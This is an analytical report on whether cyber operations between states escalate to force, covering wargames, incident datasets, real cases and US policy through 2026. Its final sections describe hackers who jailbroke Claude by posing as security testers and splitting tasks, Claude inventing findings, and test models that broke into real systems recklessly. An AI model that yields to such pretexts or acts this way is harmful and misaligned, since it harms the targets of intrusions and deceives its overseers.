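Suppose, using invented numbers, that each cyber operation provokes an average of r operations in reply. If r is 0.5, 100 extra operations provoke 50 replies, which provoke 25 more, and so on, for a total of 200. If r is 0.9, the total is 1,000. If r is above 1, the exchange keeps growing until something else stops it. Supporters of persistent engagement think American operations lower r, because harassed rivals have less time and money for attacks, while critics think they raise it. Rivalries with an r of 0.5 and 0.9 would both look stable from outside, but a much smaller increase in r would push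 the second above 1.

Healey and Jervis lean towards the pessimistic answer, which they call preliminary. They give these reasons:

- Attackers seem to have the advantage, and states act as if they do.
- A victim can hardly tell an attack from spying, defence or preparation for a later war.
- Many states and private groups take part, unlike in the Cold War contest between two superpowers.
- States use their cyber weapons all the time, in secret and with little fear of punishment.
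- Even experts don't fully understand how the networks will behave, so mistakes are likely.

These are reasons to expect instability, but they don't measure it. Healey and Jervis accept that states have so far not answered one another's cyberattacks with bombs, and they describe four mechanisms to explain how that calm could coexist with serious danger.

The first is the "pressure release" described earlier, in which hacking gives leaders a non-lethal way to respond. Healey and Jervis cite Josh Rovner, who argues that states treat hacking mainly as a contest between intelligence services, which has different rules from a military one. They agree with this account of the past but doubt that it will hold if relations between the major powers get much worse.

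The second mechanism, the "spark", is a crisis that begins with hacking. As societies come to depend on networks, an intrusion can do more harm and look more like a threat to a state's survival. A government that has hacked with impunity for years may also go too far. To show that cyber conflict has been intensifying, Healey and Jervis compare it at ten-year intervals. The US military's central cyber force had no staff in 1988, 25 in 1998, more than 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. In 2008, foreign hackers broke into the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns but only collected information. In 2016, Russia released stolen emails to influence the election. Stealing emails was an old technique, so better technology doesn't explain the change.

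The emails are better evidence than the staff numbers because they show a state crossing a line that others had respected. Staff numbers may have grown only because there are more computers to attack and defend. Healey and Jervis concede that few of the incidents were provable retaliation for earlier ones, but argue that a government may lose patience with a series of intrusions without answering any of them individually. That is plausible, but it makes their claim harder to disprove.

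Their trend also ends in 2018, so it can't show that persistent engagement made matters worse. Nakasone drew the opposite lesson from much the same history, that holding back had failed. The disagreement depends on whether the United States had been holding back. Healey and Jervis say it was "a predator long before it was prey". Iran's hackers, for instance, concentrated almost entirely on dissidents until the Stuxnet attack, after which Iran raced to build up its forces. If rivals were already responding to American hacking, the years before 2018 were partly a test of persistent engagement, with bad results.

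Secrecy makes this question hard to settle. Healey and Jervis estimate that only a few dozen American officials know about both all US operations against a particular rival and that rival's operations against the United States. The public hears about foreign attacks but rarely about American ones, and Healey and Jervis want the government to declassify more.

In the third mechanism, "pull out the big guns", the crisis starts over something other than hacking, perhaps territory. The stakes rise, so governments order more damaging cyber operations than they would have risked before. The International Crisis Wargame fits this account, since many more teams used the special cyber weapon once the enemy had invaded.

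The fourth is the "escalation inversion", in which fear of being hit first makes an acute crisis worse. Healey and Jervis compare today's cyber forces to the American bombers based close to the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. The bombers were threatening and easy to destroy on the ground, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to strike them early. A country that boasts about its hackers and neglects its defences gives its rivals the same reason to strike early. James Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told them that the incentives to begin a war with a major attack on computers and satellites are "enormous".

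Persistent engagement could make a crisis worse, because both sides would enter it with hackers already inside each other's networks. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy used depth charges against Soviet submarines, some of which carried nuclear weapons, because that was its standard procedure. Cyber units might likewise continue routine operations approved before the crisis. Delegating the authority to launch operations increases the risk of this, unless leaders can quickly withdraw that authority.

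Fischerkeller and Harknett limit their argument to competition short of armed conflict, so the third and fourth mechanisms don't refute it. But a government that adopts the doctrine can't ensure that every year will be calm. Healey and Jervis accept that Cyber Command should disrupt some attacks, but they object to making this the national strategy and would spend more on defence and crisis hotlines.

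### Does offence change a rival's behaviour?

Other critics doubt that the doctrine achieves enough to justify the risk. Valeriano and Jensen concluded in a 2019 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". In an earlier book with Ryan Maness, they found that rivals mostly respond only to minor incidents, and do so to stop an intrusion rather than to dominate the opponent.

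The first half of that conclusion counts against Healey and Jervis's argument, because a spark is less likely if attacks don't provoke attacks. The second half weakens the case for persistent engagement, though its supporters could reply that they want to obstruct rivals whether or not this deters them. Marks says that Kreps and Schneider favour this version of the policy, in which the United States disables the computers that attackers use instead of trying to frighten the attackers.

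This reply supports only part of the doctrine. Cyber Command may be able to spoil a particular operation, such as an attempt to influence an election. But in its 2018 vision, Cyber Command also predicted that obstruction would make adversaries attack less, and Valeriano and Jensen found little sign of this. Their study appeared in January 2019, however, so it mainly covers occasional attacks, and a sustained campaign might work better.

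Rivals may also misread what an operation is for. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, by the political scientist Ben Buchanan, describes how this could happen between two states that only want to protect themselves. One breaks into the other's network to learn what attacks it is planning. The other finds the intruder and can't tell whether it came to spy or to prepare an attack, so it tightens its secrecy and spies more aggressively. The first state now knows less and feels less safe, which gives it a reason to spy even more intrusively. Defending forward adds to the ambiguity, because a unit that enters a foreign network to defend its own country needs much the same access as one preparing to disable that network.

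Valeriano and Jensen consider this objection in their Atlantic Council paper, and think states can avoid the danger if leaders clearly distinguish digital from physical attacks and actively manage misunderstandings. That is hard to do. Healey and Jervis point out that the hotline between the White House and the Kremlin carries political messages and is no use for managing a fast-moving crisis.

Constant hacking also creates problems with countries that belong to neither side. Hackers hide by routing their attacks through other people's computers, often in third countries, which American officials call "gray space". Canadian documents cited by Buchanan describe an effort to acquire as many relay computers as possible outside the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most NATO members are outside that alliance, so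 disrupting a Russian operation at its source may mean deleting files in an allied country. That could violate the ally's sovereignty even if nobody would call it force. A tacit bargain between Washington and Moscow doesn't bind the country hosting the server, and its government may become less willing to share the evidence that Americans need to trace attacks.

### Is restraint just a lack of good weapons?

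Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue, against the pessimists, that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation because they are often not ready in time, have uncertain effects and reveal the flaw they exploit. They add that victims are less likely to retaliate with physical force because they have few appropriate ways to do so.

States may stay within limits because they can't do much more, which would explain the calm without any tacit agreement. A quiet record fits agreed competition and technical weakness equally well. The difference should show when the weapons improve, because restraint should last if it rests on an agreement and weaken if it rests on incapacity.

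Healey and Jervis answer that a government facing war will use whatever it has and worry less about unreliable effects or lost secrets. Persistent engagement also partly removes the first obstacle, because units that work inside foreign networks every day are more likely to have access when a crisis begins. In June 2019, for example, the United States revealed that it had planted malware in Russia's electricity grid as a deterrent.

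AI could remove other obstacles to cyberattacks. Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work around rules on classified information and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, could most obviously make up for the shortage of experts. They wouldn't necessarily make the effects of an attack more predictable, and a state that can launch many unpredictable attacks may be more dangerous than one that can launch a few.

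An article in Lawfare argues that AI is more likely to calm cyber conflict between states, because large, well-funded organisations will use it to defend themselves too. The one exception it gives is that attackers may gamble on a single dramatic strike as these targets become harder to hack, which raises the risk of unintended escalation. If that is right, AI would make ordinary years quieter and crises more dangerous, much like the pattern Healey and Jervis describe.

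### American policy up to late 2026

Persistent engagement outlasted the administration that introduced it, as the Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 but kept the practice of defending forward. In its 2023 cyber strategy, quoted by Booth and Reddie, the Defense Department concluded that cyber capabilities "held in reserve or employed in isolation" do little to deter anyone. This supports using those capabilities continually, as persistent engagement does, but it also implies that hacking alone is not enough to deter rivals.

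The second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 as part of a new approach, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. The resulting strategy, the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), is a short document published in March. It doesn't mention persistent engagement or defending forward by name, but it promises to "detect, confront, and defeat" adversaries before they break into American networks. The administration also plans to use AI agents for both defence and "disruption". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) describes the posture as more aggressive, but says it is unclear whether the administration will ask for new powers.

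The strategy fits awkwardly with agreed competition. The White House wrote, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." That could mean sanctions and indictments, which the previous four administrations also used, or missiles. Its introduction lists a crackdown on online scammers alongside the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A rival might be more careful if it thinks a hack could lead to an air strike. But it would also find it harder to learn where the upper bound lies, which rivals are supposed to learn through repeated contact.

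In August 2026, the president also brought private companies into offensive operations. A new memorandum lets approved firms conduct surveillance and attacks on certain foreign criminal groups under government direction (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*). The government has to approve each operation in writing, according to the law firm Wiley in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, so companies can't retaliate against hackers as they please.

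The US programme excludes hackers directed by a state, according to *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026). That should limit the danger, but Russia and Iran make extensive use of proxies, and a company may not know whom a gang works for. If the company disables a gang that a foreign intelligence service relies on, that service will probably see this as an American attack. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about escalation and attribution.

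Demand for military hacking has grown as well. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September 2026 that commanders request far more cyber operations than its forces can carry out (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). This suggests that officials have lost much of the reluctance that Schneider saw in the wargames of 2011 to 2016. We can't infer from this whether the doctrine of persistent engagement has worked, because commanders may want hackers to support wars and raids unrelated to it.

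The military hopes AI will help close the gap. Cyber Command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for the following year (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The Army has planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of AI agents (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). The Army is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries, according to documents obtained by Biddle (2026, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*).

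Fischerkeller and Harknett would expect more operations to speed up the learning, because they bring more contact. But people have to do that learning. An article in Just Security attributes the lack of serious escalation so far partly to careful calibration by human operators. If agents on both sides act faster than officials can follow, the officials may not know which limits their own side has been testing, and they can't reassure a rival about an operation they haven't heard of.

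### What can experiments tell us?

Most experiments present people with one incident, whereas persistent engagement involves thousands, so even small risks add up. Suppose the United States launches 1,000 operations a year, their risks are independent, and it wants to keep the chance of a serious escalation below 10% a year. Each operation then needs a risk below about 1 in 9,500. To be 95% sure of that from wargames alone, researchers would need about 28,000 games in a row without a serious escalation. *Tantalus*, which is large for a wargame, has 394. Schneider's six games without retaliation are too few to rule out a true retaliation rate as high as 39%.

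The real record is more informative about such small risks, because states have hacked one another many thousands of times without going to war over it. But those operations took place in relatively calm decades, and they weren't independent, since a single crisis could change the risk of all the operations under way at the time.

A one-incident experiment also leaves out the repetition that both sides of the argument think is important, since people can't learn a tacit limit or run out of patience after a single event. The Atlantic Council survey comes a little closer, because its two imaginary rivals had a history of recent crises. Valeriano and Jensen cite research on real disputes in which rivals with a recent history of conflict were more likely to escalate. Their survey couldn't test this, because every respondent read about the same history.

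*Tantalus* keeps the same players together for many rounds, so its data could show whether players who are hacked early become more tolerant or more vengeful, but the published results concern threats instead. Players who saw hacking as inevitable may have tolerated it, as agreed competition requires, or they may have given up.

Researchers could test the theories more directly by varying the history. Half the teams would play several rounds of frequent minor hacking, while the other half would play the same rounds without it. All of them would then suffer the same serious cyberattack, some in a calm period and some during a military standoff. The theories imply different effects of the earlier hacking:

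| Theory | Response in a calm period | Response in a standoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed competition | Milder if the attack stays within the learned limits, harsher if it breaks them | No clear prediction |
| Healey and Jervis | Mild at first, but harsher as grievances build up | Harsher |
| Borghard and Lonergan | Little difference | Little difference, unless the earlier hacking gave teams better access |

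Such a game would need live opponents on both sides, since a scripted enemy can't learn. It could show whether a dozen rounds of hacking make players more or less forgiving, although officials who have been hacked by the same country for twenty years might react differently.

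## Have states held back in real cases?

Governments have so far held back from using physical force after real cyberattacks. *Is there a cyber security dilemma?* (Beckerman, 2022) found no case of a state responding to another state's cyberattack with conventional weapons. Victims have responded with indictments, sanctions, expulsions and hacking of their own, often months later, and some have not responded openly. But most of the attacks did limited damage, so the restraint may not be due to the kind of weapon used.

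### What the incident counts show

Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues maintain a public record of hacking between rival states, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes version 2.0, which contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. The researchers used these rules:

- An incident is a whole operation by one state against another, which may include many separate cyberattacks.
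- Each entry includes a news article and a technical report about the incident.
- The dataset leaves out crime and attacks by non-state groups, though it marks state operations that a third party initiated.
- Severity runs from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an attack that directly causes massive loss of life.

Spying makes up 61% of the incidents and simple disruption 28%. Another 10.7% are "degradation" attacks, which aim to damage or destroy part of the victim's networks or their functions. Few incidents reach a severity of 5 or 6, and none goes higher.

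For response rates, we have to go back to an earlier version of the data. In their 2019 study for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016 and counted the cyber replies that came within a year:

| Cyber reply within a year | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| None known | 183 |
| Low-level, such as defacing a website | 54 |
| Stronger, as part of US efforts against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking | 25 |
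| Other stronger replies | 10 |

About a third of the operations drew a cyber reply, and only 13% drew one above the lowest level. Replies tended to match the severity of the original attack and rarely exceeded it. These figures cover only cyber replies, so a government that imposed sanctions without hacking anyone would appear in the top row.

The true rate of cyber retaliation could be well below a third, unless the researchers had good evidence of motive. Rivals hack each other anyway, so a hack that follows another within a year may have nothing to do with it. For example, if a state launched known operations against its rival at random times, averaging one every two years (an invented rate), about 39% of the rival's operations would be followed by one within a year even if nobody ever retaliated.

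### Why did the United States tolerate major attacks?

In *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, Kaminska (2021) sets spying aside and asks why the United States punished disruptive and destructive cyberattacks so lightly after promising serious consequences for attackers. Kaminska proposes that the United States is a "risk society", a sociologists' term for a society preoccupied with the dangers its own technology creates, and that such a society hesitates to retaliate in cyberspace because it might blame the wrong state or do more harm than it intended. Malware can spread to allies or back home, and the enemy may retaliate more forcefully.

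Officials' accounts support the last point. From December 2011 to May 2013, Iranian hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, recalled that the "initial instinct" was to attack back. But officials feared a worse attack on the banks, so they were wary even of breaking into servers in Iran to stop the traffic at its source.

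US officials reasoned similarly about Russia's interference in the 2016 election. President Obama approved a secret plan to plant cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure, and officials considered sanctions that could "crater" the Russian economy. They held back before the vote because they feared that Russia would retaliate by hacking voting systems. In December, the administration announced milder sanctions, which an official who worked on them later called inadequate.

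Delay also weakened the American response to NotPetya, malware that Russia released against Ukraine in June 2017. It spread around the world, hitting even the Russian oil company Rosneft, and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk, which carries about a fifth of the world's sea cargo, came to a standstill for two weeks.

The United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. The next day, American prosecutors charged 13 Russians with interfering in the 2016 election, and attention shifted to the election interference. When sanctions came in March, they covered NotPetya, the election and other hacking in a single package. Kaminska argues that this made it hard for Russia to tell how much of the punishment was for each attack.

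The evidence that American officials feared escalation is fairly strong, because several of them described the same worry and Kaminska confirmed such statements in interviews. The evidence for the "risk society" is weaker. Kaminska contrasts the United States with Iran, which American intelligence believed had attacked a Saudi oil company in August 2012 to avenge a cyberattack on its own oil industry that April. But Iran also showed some restraint, since it retaliated with a cyberattack rather than bombs.

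The United Kingdom responded even more mildly than the United States. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware, which Western governments attributed to North Korea, disrupted hospitals across England and forced them to cancel about 20,000 appointments and operations. Seven months later, the British government blamed North Korea and condemned the attack, but took no other publicly known action.

The United States may have been more willing to fight intruders quietly than to punish a government in public. That could reconcile Kaminska's picture of American caution with the dataset, in which the United States made most of the stronger cyber replies. The dataset includes spying, and according to Valeriano and Jensen, those replies were precise strikes on particular threats, launched after American hackers had waited inside the enemy's networks.

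### Victims that kept quiet

Doubt about who attacked doesn't explain every mild response. On 15 August 2012, the Shamoon malware wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and left part of an image of a burning American flag on their screens. Oil production continued because its control systems were isolated from the infected network. But the company went without email for months, and tankers queued for weeks because it couldn't process payments. Beckerman cites an estimate that the recovery and new security measures cost close to half a billion dollars.

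Most observers blamed Iran. The Saudi government treated the attack as an internal matter and never publicly named a culprit, and Iran's president was invited to a conference in Saudi Arabia that same month. The kingdom then invested in its defences. Beckerman thinks it played down the damage to protect confidence in Aramco and to deny Iran a success. Abramson and Baram likewise found that Gulf states responded to public hacks in face-saving ways, despite high confidence about the attacker.

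This fits Carson's theory that secrecy helps both sides limit a conflict. It fits Kaminska's theory less well, unless Saudi Arabia is also a risk society. But the restraint didn't end the attacks. Shamoon struck a Qatari gas company two weeks later, and new versions hit Saudi organisations in 2016 and 2017.

A later attack on Aramco allows a rare comparison with physical force. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two of its oil facilities and temporarily halved Saudi oil output. Saudi Arabia displayed the wreckage and accused Iran of sponsoring the attack, but it didn't bomb Iran. Its military restraint towards Iran was therefore not limited to cyberattacks. Unlike Shamoon, though, the visible attack led to an open accusation. The 2019 attack also did more economic damage, and relations between the two countries had changed since 2012, so we can't attribute this difference to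 visibility alone.

### Israel's strike on Hamas's hackers

In May 2019, Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers after they tried to attack a civilian target in Israel. Carlini, in *Israeli attack against Hamas cyber headquarters in Gaza (2019)*, describes it as the first publicly announced kinetic attack launched in immediate response to a non-kinetic operation during an armed conflict. It looks like Israel clearly crossed the threshold between hacking and bombing.

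But Israel and Hamas were already bombing each other. Militants fired 690 rockets from Gaza in 48 hours and Israel bombed 350 targets, according to CTech's *Israel Bombed Hamas Building to Thwart Cyber Attack* (2019). Four people died on the Israeli side, and Palestinian authorities reported 23 deaths. The Israeli military said it had stopped the cyberattack before the air strike, so it didn't need the strike to prevent the attack. Israel might well have bombed the building even without the cyberattack.

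Chesney (2019), in *Crossing a Cyber Rubicon?*, argues that observers who saw a dangerous precedent were overreacting. That seems right. Hamas is not a state, and Healey and Jervis add that Israel gave a warning, so the building was empty. SecurityWeek reports that Israel bombed another site used by Hamas hackers in May 2021, again during heavy fighting. The firebreak therefore seems to give hackers little protection once their own side is at war, but we can learn little from these strikes about how a government at peace would respond to a hack.

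### Albania breaks with Iran

Albania's response to Iran is a better example of escalation in peacetime. In July 2022, Iranian hackers attacked Albanian government systems, destroyed data and knocked public services offline. Albania had agreed to host a conference of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Albania considered invoking Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, according to the Modern War Institute. That September, it broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iran's diplomats 24 hours to leave.

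Albania escalated without using force, taking a step that most governments would regard as significant even though nobody had died and there was no visible wreckage. A study that counted only military responses would leave this out.

Although Albania is much weaker than Saudi Arabia, it retaliated more openly. It had little trade or diplomacy with Iran to lose, and its NATO membership may have made it feel safer. American investigators also helped confirm who was responsible. Cutting diplomatic ties didn't stop the hackers, who attacked Albania's border-control system a few days later.

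### Attacks on power grids

Ukraine is the nearest real equivalent to the hacked city at the start of this report. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the first attack, but there is no public evidence of a military response to either blackout.

But Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east and had strong reasons not to provoke a far more powerful neighbour. It might not have responded differently to a missile strike that caused the same blackouts. Ukraine's allies had more freedom to respond but did little. In 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a long list of operations that included the grid attacks. Kaminska objects that the list also included emails sent to spy on people,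 making it unclear which acts the United States considered most serious.

In December 2025, hackers attacked about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment, but neither electricity nor heating failed. About two and a half weeks later, the prime minister blamed groups linked to Russian intelligence, though investigators disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. Poland is in NATO and was not at war, so this was in some ways a harder test of restraint than Ukraine. But we don't know how Poland would have responded if the attack had cut off people's heating in midwinter.

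The delays in these cases vary enormously:

| Attack | Time until a government publicly blamed someone | Main open response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shamoon, 2012 | Saudi Arabia never did | Better defences |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Days | US indictment almost five years later |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Seven months | Condemnation by the UK |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Almost eight months | US sanctions a month later |
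| Hamas's failed attack, 2019 | Immediate | Air strike, during open fighting |
| Albania's government systems, 2022 | Almost eight weeks | Diplomatic break the same day |
| Poland's energy facilities, 2025 | About two and a half weeks | No armed response |

Slow attribution may have softened the response to NotPetya, but quick attribution didn't lead to a forceful response in Ukraine or Poland. The only air strike in the table came during a war.

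### Intrusions that have done no damage yet

Some hackers break into power or water networks and wait. In February 2024, American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis. China denied involvement.

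The United States responded to the Volt Typhoon intrusions by issuing warnings and, with a court's permission, removing the hackers' malware from hundreds of routers on its own territory. It didn't use force. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) outlines how such intrusions, which look much like spying, could turn a crisis into an armed conflict. Some scholars think a state that discovers an intruder could respond with force, while others have found little evidence that cyber capabilities have this effect. The American response supports the second group, but it came at a time without a military crisis.

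### Hacking alongside bombs and raids

The United States has also used cyber operations to support military action. Cyber Command supported the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar within two days. When American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, President Trump suggested that the United States had used its technical skill to turn off the city's lights. Military leaders said Cyber Command had taken part.

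When a state is hacked and bombed at the same time, observers can't separate its reactions to the two. It would therefore be a mistake to count Iran's missiles as a forceful response to hacking, since Iran had just suffered a major bombing, or to count Venezuela's lack of a counter-attack as tolerance of hacking. The American cyberattack on Iran in 2019 doesn't show how states respond to hacking either, because it was itself a response to the loss of a drone.

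### What the record can't show

Attackers presumably prefer to launch operations that they expect the victim to tolerate, so the dataset has a selection problem. Suppose every government would bomb in response to a cyberattack of severity 7 or above, and every attacker knew this. Attackers would stop at 6, and the dataset would contain no bombings. It would also contain none if governments would never bomb in response to any cyberattack.

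The Shamoon attack on Aramco may be an example of restraint. Beckerman suggests that the attackers may have known enough about the company to do serious harm while deliberately staying below the threshold for war. Commentators often treat the attackers' failure to stop oil production as a mistake.

As with the wargames, only a long run of incidents without an armed response can rule out a high rate of such responses. The table applies this to version 2.0 of the dataset, assuming that the incidents are independent and that none led to an armed response.

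| Incidents | Number | Highest rate of armed response consistent with none observed (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 433 | 0.7% |
| Disruption or degradation | About 168 | 1.8% |
| Degradation only | About 46 | 6% |
| Severity above 6 | 0 | 100% |

The record is good evidence that states rarely go to war over spying and website outages. But it is almost no evidence of how they would respond to an attack that killed hundreds of people, because no known cyberattack has done so.

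Missing incidents distort the response rate in both directions. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) accept that failed intrusions are difficult or impossible to observe. They argue that an attack nobody notices can hardly cause a crisis. That is true, but an attacker wants to know how often its operations, noticed or not, will provoke a response. Unnoticed operations provoke none, so the published rates overstate that risk.

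Secret replies have the opposite effect. Kaminska thinks a significant cyber reply would probably come to light, because malware tends to spread and security companies look for it. But a narrowly targeted operation might not spread, and even Stuxnet went unidentified for more than a year. Healey and Jervis allow that some responses to the most provocative attacks may still be secret. A bombing would be much harder to hide, so secrecy affects the evidence on cyber retaliation more than that on physical force.

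Valeriano and Maness respond to such criticism by arguing that incomplete data are better than generalising from a few famous cases like Stuxnet. They are right about ordinary hacking, but there have been too few severe attacks for any dataset to help. The Atlantic Council knows of no cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

A threat to a leader's political survival may also predict escalation better than physical damage does. Beckerman argues that leaders first reject any option that threatens their own political survival, and only then consider the national interest. A hack that seemed likely to topple a leader could therefore provoke a forceful response even if it broke nothing. Beckerman knew of no such case. The 2016 election interference is a poor test, because Obama was leaving office whoever won.

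Past restraint may also change what attackers try next. Kaminska argues that weak American responses have taught adversaries not to expect punishment, which makes further attacks more likely. If adversaries make each operation slightly more damaging than the last, they may not learn how much damage a victim will tolerate until they have exceeded it.

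## Would AI-enabled operations stay below the threshold for a forceful response?

Most AI-enabled operations would probably stay below the threshold for a forceful response, because most would still be spying or minor disruption, which governments already tolerate. But AI weakens some of the conditions that have kept responses mild. It also lets attackers launch many more operations, any of which could go wrong. None of the experiments described so far compared a hack run by AI with the same hack run by people, so we have to infer which findings apply to AI.

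### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

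The hackers got round Claude's safety training by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

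Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This campaign fits the definition of an AI-enabled operation, but its aim was ordinary espionage. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. Governments rarely respond with force to spying of any kind, so we can't conclude from this case that they are lenient towards AI-enabled operations.

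### Which sources of restraint survive?

The lack of visible damage is the source of restraint that AI changes least. Stealing files causes no visible destruction, whether a person or an AI system does it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally. If the goals stay the same, most attacks should cause as little visible damage as they do now.

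People might still react differently to an attack because AI carried it out. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that people may recoil from an attack directed by AI, even if it is more controlled than an older computer worm. His analysis, which he calls "preliminary and uncertain", considers how AI would affect 66 existing arguments about cyber conflict. Such a reaction would fit the theory that officials respond forcefully to weapons they don't understand. A survey experiment could test for it by describing the same hack to all participants and telling only half of them that AI ran it.

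AI could make attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for clues left by the people carrying out an attack, who leave fewer when AI does more of the work. If Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI model to write a script, the script is less useful for telling them apart. An attacker could also instruct the model to imitate another country's hackers. But Lohn points out that some clues remain even when AI runs the whole attack, such as the motive, the ownership of the servers and intercepted messages between commanders. Investigators can also use AI to search more evidence than they could read themselves.

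If AI speeds up attribution, it could remove a source of restraint. The United States took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and public anger can fade in that time. A government that could name the culprit within two days might face voters who were still furious and perhaps still without electricity. But attackers who expected to be named that quickly might not attack.

In the Chinese campaign, the AI company was another source of evidence. The hackers sent their requests to Anthropic's servers, so the company could study what they had asked Claude to do. It mapped the operation over ten days and published its findings two months after detecting it. Hackers can avoid leaving this evidence by downloading an openly available model and running it on their own computers. AI may therefore make some attackers easier to trace and others harder.

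Limited access to usable cyber weapons will probably restrain states less than before. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term, and that most other groups would adapt commercial or open models. States that already have skilled hackers would then gain the most at first.

More weapons wouldn't necessarily make a crisis more dangerous. If AI can produce a new weapon whenever a state needs one, the state would feel less of the pressure to strike early that Healey and Jervis describe. But AI also helps defenders fix flaws, so each weapon may stop working sooner. Lohn gives both arguments, and it is unclear which effect will be larger.

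Of the reasons states have shown restraint after cyberattacks, the limited damage is the least likely to last. A single attack may fail for reasons the attacker didn't foresee, but an attacker with many AI agents can try several targets at once. Lohn gives the example of simultaneous attacks on a police station, a fire department, a dam and the electric grid. Attacking them all makes it more likely that at least one attack succeeds in time, but also that one does far more damage than the attacker wanted.

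British officials expect AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. If such attacks killed many people, states' restraint after milder hacks would be a poor guide to how they would respond.

### State attacks, crime and accidents

AI-assisted attacks became more common in autumn 2026. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was uncovering old flaws on a huge scale, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

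Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

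A rise in attacks isn't necessarily a rise in state attacks. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its supporting systems in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% of them had links to states. That percentage can't be applied to all AI-assisted attacks, because it covers the kind of target that interests governments most and predates the autumn rise.

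Whether an attack comes from criminals or a state matters because governments usually treat crime as a problem for the police. But a surge in crime can also affect how governments respond to other states, since a state may draw less suspicion when thousands of criminals are using the same tools. Investigators can also mistake criminals for a state, as in 1998, when American investigators initially blamed Iraq for the work of three teenagers.

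Some AI-run intrusions in 2026 had no hostile attacker. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

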